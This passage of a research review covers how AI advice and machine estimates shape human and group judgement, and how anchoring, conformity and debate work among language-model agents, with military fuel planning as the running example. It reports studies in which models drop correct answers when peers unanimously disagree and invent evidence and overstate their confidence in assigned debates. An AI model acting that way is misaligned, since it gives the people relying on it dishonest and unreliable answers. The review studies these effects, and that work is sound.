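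In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who saw the AI's labels misclassified an average of 2.2 of those ten images, against 0.7 among those who worked alone. The difference was 0.59 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. In the second experiment, with 199 people, the researchers later switched the AI off. People who had used it still made more errors on the same kind of image than people who had not. They also applied its wrong label more often to images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, a kind the AI had never labelled (2.9 of five images, against 2.2 in the other group).

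The third experiment, with 197 people, varied whether participants worked first with the AI or alone. Those who began with the AI made almost as many errors after it stopped advising them. Those who began alone misclassified only 7 per cent of the critical images, but 37 per cent once the AI started advising them, so earlier success at the task did not protect them. Noticing that the AI made mistakes wasn't enough either, since 81 per cent of participants said they had noticed some.

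*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three new experiments by the same researchers, testing whether a warning before the task reduces the effect. In the third, 243 people either used the AI without a warning, used it after reading that such systems can be biased and wrong, or worked alone throughout. The table shows how often people in the 2023 and 2026 experiments misclassified the kind of image that the AI always got wrong. The last column compares the extra errors AI users made, relative to people working without the AI, before and after the AI's help stopped.

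| Experiment | Errors with the AI | Errors after the AI stopped | Errors without the AI | Share of extra errors that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 6%, then 5% | 45% |
| 2023, third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% | 87% |
| 2026, third experiment, no warning | 35% | 24% | 4%, then 6% | 58% |
| 2026, third experiment, warning | 32% | 15% | 4%, then 6% | 32% |

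The warning looks useful, but the evidence from this experiment is weak. After the AI stopped, people who had read the warning did not differ significantly from either people who had never used the AI or people who had used it without a warning. While the AI was on, the warning made little difference. It worked better in the second experiment of 2026, with 198 people, where those who had read it made about half as many errors after the AI stopped.

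The first experiment of 2026 compared two ways to describe the AI's accuracy. Students who read that 20 per cent of its recommendations were wrong misclassified 13 per cent of the critical images while using it. Those who read that 80 per cent were correct misclassified 20 per cent, and those who read neither misclassified 29 per cent. The difference between the two wordings could have been due to chance. Neither this information nor the general warning in the second experiment significantly changed how people classified the ambiguous images.

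The effect varied widely between people. In the third experiment of 2023, people who had used the AI made errors on an average of 33 per cent of the critical images after it stopped, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points. Some must have copied most of its errors, while many copied few or none. One officer on a staff could therefore absorb a tool's bias while another who used it for just as long does not.

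These participants learned a wrong rule. The military equivalent would be an officer who works for months with a tool that leaves mud out of its estimates, comes to think mud is unimportant, and still believes this after moving to a headquarters with a different tool. The experiments lasted about a quarter of an hour and used laypeople, so they cannot show how long such a habit would last in a professional. Vicente and Matute cite one case from practice, in which Kwong and colleagues reported that clinicians' decisions had changed after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions.

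### Bias that grows through repeated use

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traces a bias from people to a machine and back to other people. Fifty participants saw sets of twelve faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" for 53 per cent. An image-recognition network trained on these 5,000 answers then classified 65 per cent of new sets as sad.

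Another 50 people then worked with the network. For each set, they answered first, then saw the network's answer and could change their own. Over 300 sets, their first answers became more biased. They first called 51 per cent of the sets sad in the first block of trials and 61 per cent in the last. They averaged 56 per cent across all the blocks, compared with 50 per cent before they worked with the network, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations.

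Copying cannot explain this drift, because participants had not yet seen the network's answer to the set they were judging. Having officers write down their own estimates before they open the planning tool should work well the first time, but after weeks of daily use those estimates may already contain some of the tool's bias.

Glickman and Sharot also ran the sequence with people in place of the network. The second group studied the first group's answers, then judged new sets and called 55 per cent of them sad, not significantly more than the first group had. The third group saw the second group's answers, and its judgements did not become more biased.

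To find out whether the network's answers or its reputation made the difference, the researchers gave two more groups false information about where the answers came from:

| Actual source of the answers | Source according to the researchers | "More sad" in first block | "More sad" in last block | Changed own answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 51% | 61% | 33% |
| Network | Person | 51% | 55% | 17% |
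| People | AI | 49% | 55% | 32% |
| People | Person | No significant change over time | No significant change over time | 11% |

Both the source of the answers and their label mattered. People drifted most when the answers came from the network and they knew it. But they also drifted when they saw human answers presented as AI answers, and they changed their minds after a disagreement almost three times as often as when they knew the answers came from people. In a headquarters, someone might type an officer's rough guess into a planning system, and the next section could mistake it for the system's figure. On these results, the label alone would give the guess more influence.

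In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots travelled from left to right. One of the algorithms they worked with overstated the percentage by 25 points on average, and over 30 trials with it, their own estimates were about two points higher than before. In a follow-up, 50 people worked with a biased algorithm for five blocks of trials. Their estimates shifted by five points on average, and the shift grew by about one point per block. In both experiments, people adopted only a small part of the algorithm's error.

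An accurate algorithm improved people's own estimates in the same way, so a staff that works with a good tool may become better at estimating without it. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large. Officers' own answers are therefore a poor guide to whether a tool has influenced them.

Glickman and Sharot describe a feedback loop in which small errors snowball, but their experiment tested only one round. The network enlarged the original bias, and people then moved towards its answers, though the last group stayed below the network's 65 per cent. The researchers did not train a second network on the answers of people who had worked with the first, so they did not test the prediction that further rounds would continue to increase the bias.

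### How a chain loses uncertainty

The linear model of a chain, in which each office moves the figure it receives part of the way towards its own estimate, cannot produce the increase from 53 to 65 per cent. The increase came from the way the network handled the first group's unreliable answers, which were right only 63 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained the network on correct answers and switched 3 per cent of them to create the same small bias, the network's bias stayed at 3 percentage points. When they trained it on random answers, 53 per cent of which were "more sad", it classified every set as "more sad".

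Simple arithmetic explains the extreme case. If the answers have nothing to do with the faces, a network that always answers "more sad" will match 53 per cent of them. One that reproduces the original mix at random will match only

0.53² + 0.47² = 0.502

or about 50 per cent. Always giving the more common answer is therefore the better way to predict the training answers. But it turns a nearly even split into unanimity, and the split was the only sign of how uncertain the answers were.

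An office can lose information about uncertainty in the same way without any software. Suppose fuel consumption was normal on 53 of the last 100 days and high on the other 47. If an office reports only the most likely condition for each coming day, it will report "normal" every time. The next office will then plan for no high days, when it should expect almost half the days to be high. Passing on both counts would prevent this.

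The chain of people did not amplify the bias, but participants passed on only "more sad" or "more happy", so a person who was almost sure sent the same message as a person who was guessing. Similarly, a fuel figure without a range does not show how certain the estimate is.

### Which design is closest to a staff

Bixter and Luhmann's participants were like an officer who reads two documents and makes one estimate, while the people who lost their AI adviser were like an officer who has moved to another headquarters or lost access to the network. No one in either study passed a figure on to another person.

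Glickman and Sharot's sequence comes closest to a planning chain, because one group's answers become the next group's input. But participants in the last group judged every case for themselves before they saw anyone else's answer, whereas a staff section that edits the previous section's spreadsheet starts from the figure already in it. The finding that bias did not grow in the chain of people may therefore understate the risk of passing figures between offices.

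A closer test would give the first person in a chain a wrong machine estimate in litres, together with a range. Each person would revise the figure and send it on, as forecasters do when they take over from a colleague. Other chains would start from a correct estimate or from none. The researchers would record the figure each person sent and whether the range was still attached. They would also need each person's private estimate, because people can pass on a number they don't believe.

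## Experiments in which groups receive a machine's recommendation

Vicente and Matute's participants adopted a machine's errors while working alone. Staff officers also discuss the machine's output, which could help them catch its errors or give them more reasons to accept it. Chiang, Lu and colleagues tested this in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023) by showing the same machine predictions to individuals and to small groups.

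### Individuals and groups with a risk score

The researchers recruited 326 people online to predict whether criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend within two years. Each case described a defendant by eight features, such as age, race and number of earlier crimes. Participants also saw a yes-or-no prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk score that several US states have used and which predates today's language models.

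Ninety-three people worked alone, and 233 worked in 92 groups. The groups started with three members, but 43 of them lost one. Each group discussed each case by text chat and had to agree on an answer. Everyone first practised on eight cases and learned the true outcomes. COMPAS was right on five of the eight, and participants did about as well. They then judged six more cases without feedback, and saw the machine's prediction before giving any answer of their own.

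| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the machine, all cases | 60% | 73% |
| Agreed when the machine was right | 63% | 76% |
| Agreed when the machine was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Correct answers | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups agreed with the machine significantly more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, but the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. COMPAS was right on only 57 per cent of the cases from which the researchers drew these six, so the groups' extra agreement helped them about as often as it hurt them. If the rates of agreement stayed the same, groups would be more accurate than individuals with any machine that is right more than about 54 per cent of the time. Their accuracy would be about 7 percentage points higher with a machine that is right 80 per cent of the time, and about 4 points lower with one that is right 40 per cent.

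The groups may not have relied on the machine too much overall. In a pilot study, people who judged the cases without COMPAS were right only 47.5 per cent of the time, less often than the machine. Always copying the machine would have been about as accurate as the groups were. But discussion did not help people tell good predictions from bad ones. Individuals agreed with the machine 10 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and groups only 8 points more often. Groups also understood no better than individuals which features influenced the machine's predictions.

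Discussion narrowed the racial gap in accuracy. Individuals were 14 points less accurate on Black defendants than on white ones, but groups were only 2 points less accurate. COMPAS wrongly predicts reoffending more often for Black defendants, so groups could follow a biased machine more often than individuals did without becoming less fair by this measure.

### Starting points and tie-breakers

The chat logs may show why groups followed the machine more. Many groups began with its prediction, and members often agreed or disagreed with it before anyone had discussed the defendant. Some members cited it to support their own view, and some reposted it to remind the others. Other groups never mentioned it.

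The experiment's design encouraged groups to start from the prediction, because the chat opened with a message from a "risk analysis bot" that stated it. The bot therefore had the advantage that the first speaker has in Hartmann and Rafiee Rad's model.

Groups also used the prediction to settle disagreements. One member wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." This habit alone could explain most of the difference between groups and individuals. Suppose each group member would follow the machine with a probability of 0.6, the rate among people who worked alone. In groups of three the majority decides, and in groups of two the members follow the machine whenever they disagree. The probabilities that a group follows the machine are then

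groups of three: 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.65

groups of two: 1 − 0.4² = 0.84

The calculated average for the 49 groups of three and 43 groups of two is 0.74, close to the actual rate of 0.73. The same calculation gives 0.77 for cases where the machine was right, compared with an actual rate of 0.76, and 0.65 for cases where it was wrong, compared with 0.68. If the pairs had tossed a coin whenever they disagreed, the overall rate would have been 0.63.

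Groups could therefore have followed the machine more often even if discussion did not increase anyone's trust in it. The close match may be partly luck, because members' opinions on a case are not independent and groups of three also used the machine as a tie-breaker. Comparing the groups of two with the groups of three would be a better test.

Another of the study's results fits this explanation poorly. When participants signed up, they judged eight cases without the machine, and Chiang and colleagues used these answers to measure how race and the seriousness of the charge affected each person's predictions. They classed a group as cognitively diverse if even its two most similar members differed in the direction of these effects. The 13 diverse groups followed the machine in 60 per cent of cases and the other 79 groups in 75 per cent, but the diverse groups were not reliably more accurate.

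A group of three counts as diverse only if all three members differ from one another, so most of the diverse groups were probably pairs. Their members should have disagreed often and, if they used the machine to break ties, followed it more. Instead they followed it less, but 13 groups are too few to settle the matter, and the researchers warn against reading much into this analysis.

A confident member could also turn a group against the machine. In one chat, two people accepted a third's argument that the defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile. Groups that rejected a wrong prediction were more confident in their answer than individuals who did (4.1 against 3.8 on a five-point scale). Chiang and colleagues suggest that groups defer to the machine when members have weak and conflicting opinions, and reject it when somebody has a strong reason to. Most officers would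 have only weak opinions about a fuel forecast for unfamiliar roads.

### Pairs that discount advice

Research on advice from other people points the opposite way. In *The cost of collaboration* (2012), Minson and Mueller reported that pairs gave other people's numerical estimates less weight than individuals did. Participants made their own estimates first, alone or in pairs, and then saw someone else's. The pairs' own estimates were more accurate than the individuals', and the pairs were more confident in them. Based on a statistical analysis, Minson and Mueller attributed the lower weight to this confidence.

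According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Collaboration Can Breed Overconfidence*, the study had 252 participants, and the pairs' neglect of outside input cancelled out the benefit of working together. The abstract of *The Cost of Collaboration* adds that pairs were no better at judging the relative accuracy of their own estimates.

Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt replied in *Groups Weight Outside Information Less Than Individuals Do Because They Should* that giving advice less weight can be sensible for groups. If everyone is equally accurate and their errors are independent, one person should give a colleague's estimate half the weight. A pair should give an outside estimate only a third of the weight, because it already has two estimates of its own.

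However, two people who have just talked a problem through may share the same mistaken assumptions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the right weight for the outside estimate rises from 0.33 to 0.43. If the advice also comes from a pair, the right weight is again 0.5. Minson and Mueller describe comparing pairs advised by pairs with individuals advised by individuals, so Schultze and colleagues' argument does not justify the difference Minson and Mueller found.

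The same reasoning applies to a machine. If a fuel calculator's errors have half the standard deviation of an officer's, one officer should give its estimate a weight of 0.8. Two officers should give it 0.67 if they have estimated independently, or 0.75 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. A pair that gave it only 0.4 would be making too little use of good evidence.

Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2019) returned to the question in *Why dyads heed advice less than individuals do*, which reports three studies of 303 pairs and 194 individuals. Their explanation starts from the idea that pairs understand outside advice adds less once two people have contributed.

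### Why groups might follow machines but discount people

Minson and Mueller's pairs had settled on a figure before they saw any advice, but the groups with COMPAS had not. People hold on to a first answer even when a machine contradicts it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets in which people judged cases with and without AI advice. When the AI contradicted someone's first answer and was right, the person adopted its answer only 34 per cent of the time. A group that has not yet agreed on a figure has none to defend, but a pair that has agreed may hold on more firmly than one person would, because both members would have to reopen the discussion to change it.

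Whether the advice comes from a person or a machine seems to matter less, although the evidence conflicts. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made a numerical forecast, saw advice and could then revise their forecast. On average, they moved 41 per cent of the way towards a personal AI's advice and 44 per cent towards a human expert's. This suggests that people do not automatically prefer a machine's number. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, however, people changed their minds more readily when they believed that human answers came from an AI.

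The advisers also differed in credibility. Minson and Mueller's participants received estimates from their peers and had no obvious reason to think these were better than their own. The groups with COMPAS had seen the machine's results in practice and were about to judge cases that people judged badly without help.

The type of answer probably matters too. Two officers who favour 60,000 and 70,000 litres can agree on 65,000 without consulting the tool again. But people who disagree about whether a defendant will reoffend have no middle answer, and the machine's prediction is a convenient way to break the tie.

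The experiments with COMPAS and with pairs differ in all these respects at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters most. An experiment on groups would have to vary the order, the source and the type of answer separately. Until then, which of the existing experiments staff work most resembles depends on the meeting. Officers who each estimate fuel needs in litres before seeing the tool's output are more like Minson and Mueller's pairs, and may give a good tool too little weight. Officers who see the tool's output and then decide whether five trucks are enough are more like the groups with COMPAS.

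### A language model that objects

Planners often assign someone to argue against the group's preferred option, but a junior officer may be reluctant to do this in front of a commander. In a later experiment, Chiang, Lu and colleagues gave the role to GPT-3.5, a language model long since surpassed (*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, 2024).

The 350 participants again predicted reoffending in groups of two or three. This time, members answered alone before they saw the machine's prediction. They then discussed the case and could change their answers, and the majority decided.

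The researchers deliberately gave their prediction model, RiskComp, a weakness by removing Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult offences from its training data. In tests, the model was right on 66 per cent of all cases but only 48 per cent of cases involving such defendants. The practice cases also left out these defendants, so participants could not discover the weakness before they started. A staff would be in a similar position if it had tested a fuel tool only on dry roads.

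The language model objected either to the machine's prediction or to the view that most members first held. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or took part throughout. When it took part throughout, it classified each new message and replied if the writer was defending the position it had to oppose. A fifth set of groups worked without the language model.

| When GPT-3.5 objected | Objections to the machine's prediction | Objections to the majority's view |
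|---|---|---|
| At the start only | Slightly more agreement with correct predictions (p = 0.062) | No significant effect |
| Throughout the discussion | More correct decisions (p = 0.047) | No significant effect |

The version of the objector that argued against the machine throughout the discussion raised accuracy by 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about 7 percentage points. The evidence is weak, because the researchers compared four versions with groups that had no objector, and the p-value of 0.047 would not be significant after a standard correction for four comparisons. The improvement also came mainly from familiar cases. No version significantly reduced agreement with the machine's wrong predictions, which is what a staff would most want an objector to do.

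Brief objections at the start may even have made groups follow correct predictions more often. Members may have considered the criticisms, found them weak and become surer of the machine. This would help when the prediction is right, but a weak objection to a wrong prediction could also make members surer of the machine.

GPT-3.5 received the machine's prediction but no information about the data behind it, so it had little basis for objecting more strongly to the unfamiliar cases. Chiang and colleagues suggest giving the objector such information. For a fuel forecast, this could include the fact that the consumption rates come from dry roads. A newer model might then argue more convincingly, but it could also persuade a group to reject a correct forecast.

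Groups that faced the persistent objector had longer discussions and the highest accuracy, but they rated their own performance lowest. They also found their teammates' information less useful than groups without an objector did. Some participants complained that the model repeated itself or asked for facts nobody had. A staff that judged the method by how meetings felt might therefore abandon it even if it worked.

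### Advice from several AI systems

Officers can now ask several AI systems the same question, and agreement between the answers can look like confirmation. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people in Japan advice from one, three or five AI systems. Working alone, participants answered 50 yes-or-no questions about people's incomes, reoffending or speed dates. They gave an initial answer, read the systems' predictions and explanations one after another, and then gave a final answer. Each system was right in 70 per cent of cases.

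Showing participants three systems' recommendations instead of one improved their accuracy on income (from 71 to 74 per cent) and on dating (from 64 to 68 per cent), but not significantly on reoffending. Showing them five instead of one did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. Whether the systems agreed mattered more than how many there were. The table shows how often participants changed their answer when most of the systems contradicted it.

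| Systems' answers | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agree | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Two against one | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Five agree | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Four against one | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Three against two | 30% | 21% | 28% |

People were much more likely to abandon a correct answer when the systems were unanimous. Participants who started with the right answer about someone's income kept it only 21 per cent of the time when all three systems were wrong, but 60 per cent of the time when one of the three disagreed with the other two. The researchers did not control which cases the systems agreed on, and systems tend to agree on easier cases, so some of the difference may come from the cases rather than the agreement.

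Giving more weight to unanimous advice is reasonable if the advisers make independent errors. Three independent systems that are each right 70 per cent of the time will be right in 93 per cent of the cases where they agree. But the systems in this experiment were decision trees (simple chains of yes-or-no rules) trained on the same 500 cases, so they were likely to share some errors. Military planning tools that use the same consumption rates also share errors.

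*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* found that when people saw advice from one AI, they gave it a weight of 0.65 in their final forecasts if it was an enterprise AI and 0.55 if it was a personal one, although both estimates are imprecise. When they saw advice from both, they kept about a third of the weight on their own first forecast, so the weight they gave the second AI seems to have come mostly from the first.

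On these figures, an officer who starts with an estimate of 65,000 litres and sees 50,000 from one AI would revise it to between about 55,000 and 57,000. If both AIs gave 50,000, the revised estimate would be about 55,000, so the second AI adds little to the officer's error.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

In the experiment with COMPAS, the machine sometimes broke ties between people. Berger and colleagues propose having a person break ties instead. One person and the AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer.

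This amounts to a majority vote among two people and a machine. If people are right with probability h, the machine with probability m, and their errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability

hm + h(1 − m)h + (1 − h)mh

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the machine are both right, where only the first person is right and the tie-breaker agrees with them, and where only the machine is right and the tie-breaker agrees with it. With h = 0.7 and m = 0.8, the result is 0.83, which is higher than for either the person or the machine alone.

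Berger and colleagues combined existing answers from their ten datasets rather than running new groups. The datasets contain more than 41,000 judgements on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest. The procedure was more accurate than people with AI advice in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with people who received an explanation along with the AI's advice.

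The advantage came from cases where the AI was right. When it disagreed with the first person and was right, the tie-breaker sided with it 71 per cent of the time. People who had already answered accepted its advice about half as often. When the AI was wrong, the tie-breaker rejected its answer only 47 per cent of the time, whereas people who received its advice directly and disagreed with it kept their own correct answer 80 per cent of the time. Cases that mislead a machine often mislead people too, even those who have not seen its answer.

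Overall, the procedure was 10.4 points more accurate than people with advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, it improves accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 53 per cent of the time. The AI systems in these datasets were right 77 per cent of the time. RiskComp was right on only 48 per cent of the cases it had not been trained for, so on such cases the procedure would probably be less accurate than people with advice.

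Part of the benefit may come from the extra person rather than the order of judgement. The procedure needed a tie-breaker in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, while the people with AI advice had no colleague to ask. Comparing the procedure with two people who both saw the advice would separate the two effects. The benefit was largest when the tie-breaker was one of the more accurate people, so a headquarters could reserve its most experienced supply officer for the forecasts on which a colleague and the tool disagree.

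To use this method for fuel, a staff would have to decide how close two figures must be to count as agreement. Suppose it allows a gap of 5,000 litres. The tool estimates 50,000 litres, and an officer who has not seen that figure estimates 62,000, so a second officer, who has seen neither figure, makes another estimate of 66,000. The staff could then take the middle figure, 62,000, which is much closer than the tool's estimate to the 65,000 litres that the brigade will burn. But if the first officer had used the tool's published consumption rates and arrived at 52,000, the staff would have counted the two figures as agreement and would not have asked for another estimate.

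## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

Another machine, rather than a person, may check a machine's figure. In a multi-agent system, several running copies of one or more language models, called agents, work on a task in different roles. One agent might read the fuel forecast of 50,000 litres a day, a second convert it into truckloads and a third write the convoy order. Software copies the first agent's answer into the second agent's prompt, along with instructions for the second agent's role. Unless the designers add this information, the second agent receives the figure without its source or any indication of how uncertain it is.

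Agents that run on the same model may also share errors. Their answers vary because the model picks words partly at random, but a misconception from training can appear in most of them. Different models share fewer errors. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models look for mistakes in GPT-4's answers. A hypothetical judge who always sided with the correct model would have made 18 to 77 per cent fewer errors than the better model alone.

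### Anchoring in a single model

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models with the kind of "higher or lower" questions that psychologists use with people. The average anchoring index was 0.34 for GPT-4o, 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.62 for a very small Llama model. Experiments on people typically find 0.4 to 0.6, but those experiments used different questions, so GPT-4o is not necessarily less anchored than a person. The averages may also be too high, because the researchers ignored the sign of the index and so counted answers that moved away from the anchor as anchored.

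Irrelevant numbers, in sentences such as "The slot machine stopped on 114", clearly changed GPT-4o's answers on 13 per cent of questions, compared with 37 per cent for the "higher or lower" anchors.

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were among the least anchored models. Their reasoning may not be the reason, because they differ from the other models in many ways and *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that more reasoning did not reduce anchoring in the seven models it tested. Telling models to restate every number in the prompt lowered anchoring slightly on all five test questions, but the effect was not quite statistically significant.

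Newer models can be more anchored than older ones. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), models counted the errors in a text after reading a prompt that sometimes stated a number. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed that number closely, and Gemini 3.1 much less. When the stated number was too low, GPT-5.4 scored 1.93 on the paper's index of sensitivity, compared with 0.75 for the older GPT-4o. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) found that numbers embedded in images also shifted the scores six models gave those images. A figure on a briefing slide might have a similar effect.

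A model's confidence also seems to affect how strongly an anchor influences it. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work by Owusu and Feldman in which models with low confidence moved towards an anchor even when their own answers were accurate, while confident models resisted it even when they were wrong. A model that is unsure of its fuel forecast for unfamiliar roads may therefore stay close to the planning tool's figure.

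*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) separates anchoring from justified reliance on a number by presenting the same number once as the output of a random-number generator and once as a figure from a reliable source, then subtracting one anchoring index from the other. A model that gives weight to the reliable figure but not the random one should show a large difference. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) ran an anchoring experiment in 2,430 versions to show that results can also depend on details of the test. The versions varied the model, the question, the distance of the anchor and how the prompt introduced it.

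### Giving way to other agents

In Solomon Asch's 1951 psychology experiments, people went along with a unanimous group's wrong answer in about 32 per cent of trials. Researchers now run similar tests on language models. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) introduces a benchmark called BenchForm, and *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) gives a model seven identical wrong answers before asking for its own.

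*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports results for 23 models that anyone can download. Each model answered alone, then answered again after reading that several other models unanimously disagreed. The models dropped 22.8 per cent of their correct answers on multiple-choice questions and 71.0 per cent on questions that required them to recall a fact without any options. A fuel forecast in litres is more like the second kind, because its prompt lists no possible answers.

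Unanimous peers also led models to replace wrong answers with right ones. A system that never yielded to its peers would lose this benefit, and the paper argues that existing remedies weaken helpful conformity along with the harmful kind.

How often agents give in varies greatly between models. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), agents running on Qwen3.5-4B gave in 8 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the larger Qwen3.6-27B and 90 per cent for a Llama model. The researchers also found traces of the original premise in the internal activity of agents that had given in, although these were faint in the Llama model. The next agent in a chain receives only the text, so it cannot see these traces.

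Newer, more capable models also conform. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found conformity in every frontier model it tested, mostly when the suggested answer was close to the model's own. Ten peers often had no more effect than five. One risk, according to the paper, is that a series of small, plausible steps could move a model far from its original answer.

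### Debate and voting

Designers often let agents debate in the hope that they will correct each other. In a typical debate, each agent first answers alone. Then, for two or more rounds, it receives the others' answers and reasons before answering again. A majority vote decides the final answer.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of discussion from that of voting. They gave groups of five copies of the same model seven tests on subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and common sense. The table shows average accuracy.

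| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five agents, vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Five agents, vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five agents, vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting without debate had the best average for both models. For Qwen2.5-7B, its whole lead over debate came from the two mathematics tests. On arithmetic, one agent was right 81 per cent of the time, five agents that voted without debating 99 per cent, and five that debated for two rounds before voting 76 per cent. On the five other tests, two rounds of debate did about a point better than voting alone. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, which the researchers gave only two of the tests, debate and voting did about equally well.

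Agents with correct arithmetic did not reliably convince the other agents. This is surprising because, among people, a group member who can demonstrate the right answer often convinces the others.

#### Why debate may leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, debate does not change an agent's expected accuracy. In their model, each agent has a weight for every possible answer. Suppose the weights are 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so that the agent answers correctly with probability 3/5, or 0.6. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it, including itself. In a group of five, an average of three agents give the right answer and two the wrong one. The average new probability is therefore

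(3 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 0.6

In a single debate, the probability can rise to 0.8 if all five agents are right, or fall to 0.3 if all are wrong. These changes cancel out on average. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

In this example, a majority of the five agents is right 68 per cent of the time before the debate and 67 per cent after one round. Accuracy falls slightly because the agents have all heard the same answers and are more likely to be wrong together.

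How discussion changes a group's accuracy depends on what the agents do with each other's answers. In the basic case, they start with the same weights, see everyone's answers and count each answer equally, so an agent that shows the others a complete vehicle list has no more influence than one that guesses. Accuracy can rise if correct answers have more influence than wrong ones.

Choi and colleagues tested this by letting agents keep any correct answer for the rest of the debate. This raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B groups after five rounds from 71 to 83 per cent. The method can't be used in practice because it requires the correct answer in advance. Two usable versions favoured the majority's answer instead and reached 74 to 76 per cent, which was better than ordinary debate but worse than a simple vote.

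#### When debate makes answers worse

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested debate in ten groups of three agents, which ran on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B or a mixture. After debate, accuracy on common-sense questions fell in all ten groups, though in some by less than a percentage point. Accuracy on school mathematics rose in six groups. It rose from 88.4 to 92.8 per cent in a group of one GPT-4o-mini agent and two Llama agents, for example, but fell from 82.6 to 75.8 per cent in a group of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent.

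Across the tests, agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They were most likely to drop a right answer when no other agent agreed with it. Telling the models that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers did not significantly reduce changes from right to wrong.

### Debates in which different models helped

Debate has worked better in some newer experiments with different models of similar ability. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) comes closest to a staff's task because its models made numerical estimates. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite estimated how many plastic disks were in a jar from a photograph, with a one-euro coin beside the jar for scale. The 14 jars held between 38 and 589 disks. The models then discussed each jar in short messages until they agreed.

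The figures the models agreed on after discussion were more accurate than the averages of their first estimates. The typical error fell from a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.5 (converted from the paper's logarithmic scale), but estimates this far off would still be useless for planning fuel. Showing the models each other's numbers without letting them discuss also reduced the error, though by less.

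Three copies of the same model gained nothing from discussion. Gemini's own estimates were more accurate than the mixed group's, so a user who knew which model was best would have done better using it alone. But the best model depended on the task. Gemini was best at estimating disks and forecasting football results, while Claude was best at judging research papers.

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, found a similar pattern with the larger GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models gave probabilities for 202 real events, then read each other's forecasts and reasons and revised their own. When all three had the same background information, the mixed groups' error fell by about 4 per cent on a standard measure (p = 0.017). Groups of identical models did not improve, and Schneider and Schramm suggest that shared training may be the reason.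 The evidence is modest, since a simple correction for the four kinds of group compared would raise the p-value to 0.068.

These results are compatible with Choi and colleagues' proof, which in its basic form covers agents that start with the same weights. Different models can bring different knowledge to a debate, but Wynn and colleagues' mixed groups often did worse, perhaps because their members differed so much in ability. Alone, GPT-4o-mini solved 93 per cent of the mathematics problems and Mistral-7B solved 34 per cent. Chen and colleagues found that when two models of unequal ability sought agreement, the stronger one tended to give up correct judgements, and the pair performed close to the average of its members.

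The agents' instructions also affect the quality of their answers. When Chen and colleagues told models to argue for opposite answers, the models invented evidence and overstated their confidence, and for four of six pairs the result was far worse than the stronger model's alone. A third method asked the models to supply evidence that the other had missed, and software checked their quotations against the source. This was the only method that did better on average than the stronger model alone. Under this method, agents discussing a fuel forecast would have to quote the vehicle list or consumption reports.

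None of these debates began with one wrong figure that every agent had seen, so they don't directly test whether debate removes an anchor. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, describe one way in which it could. In their model, an agent moves partly towards its neighbour's opinion and partly towards what its training inclines it to answer:

new opinion = opinion + α × (neighbour's opinion − opinion) + β × (inclination − opinion)

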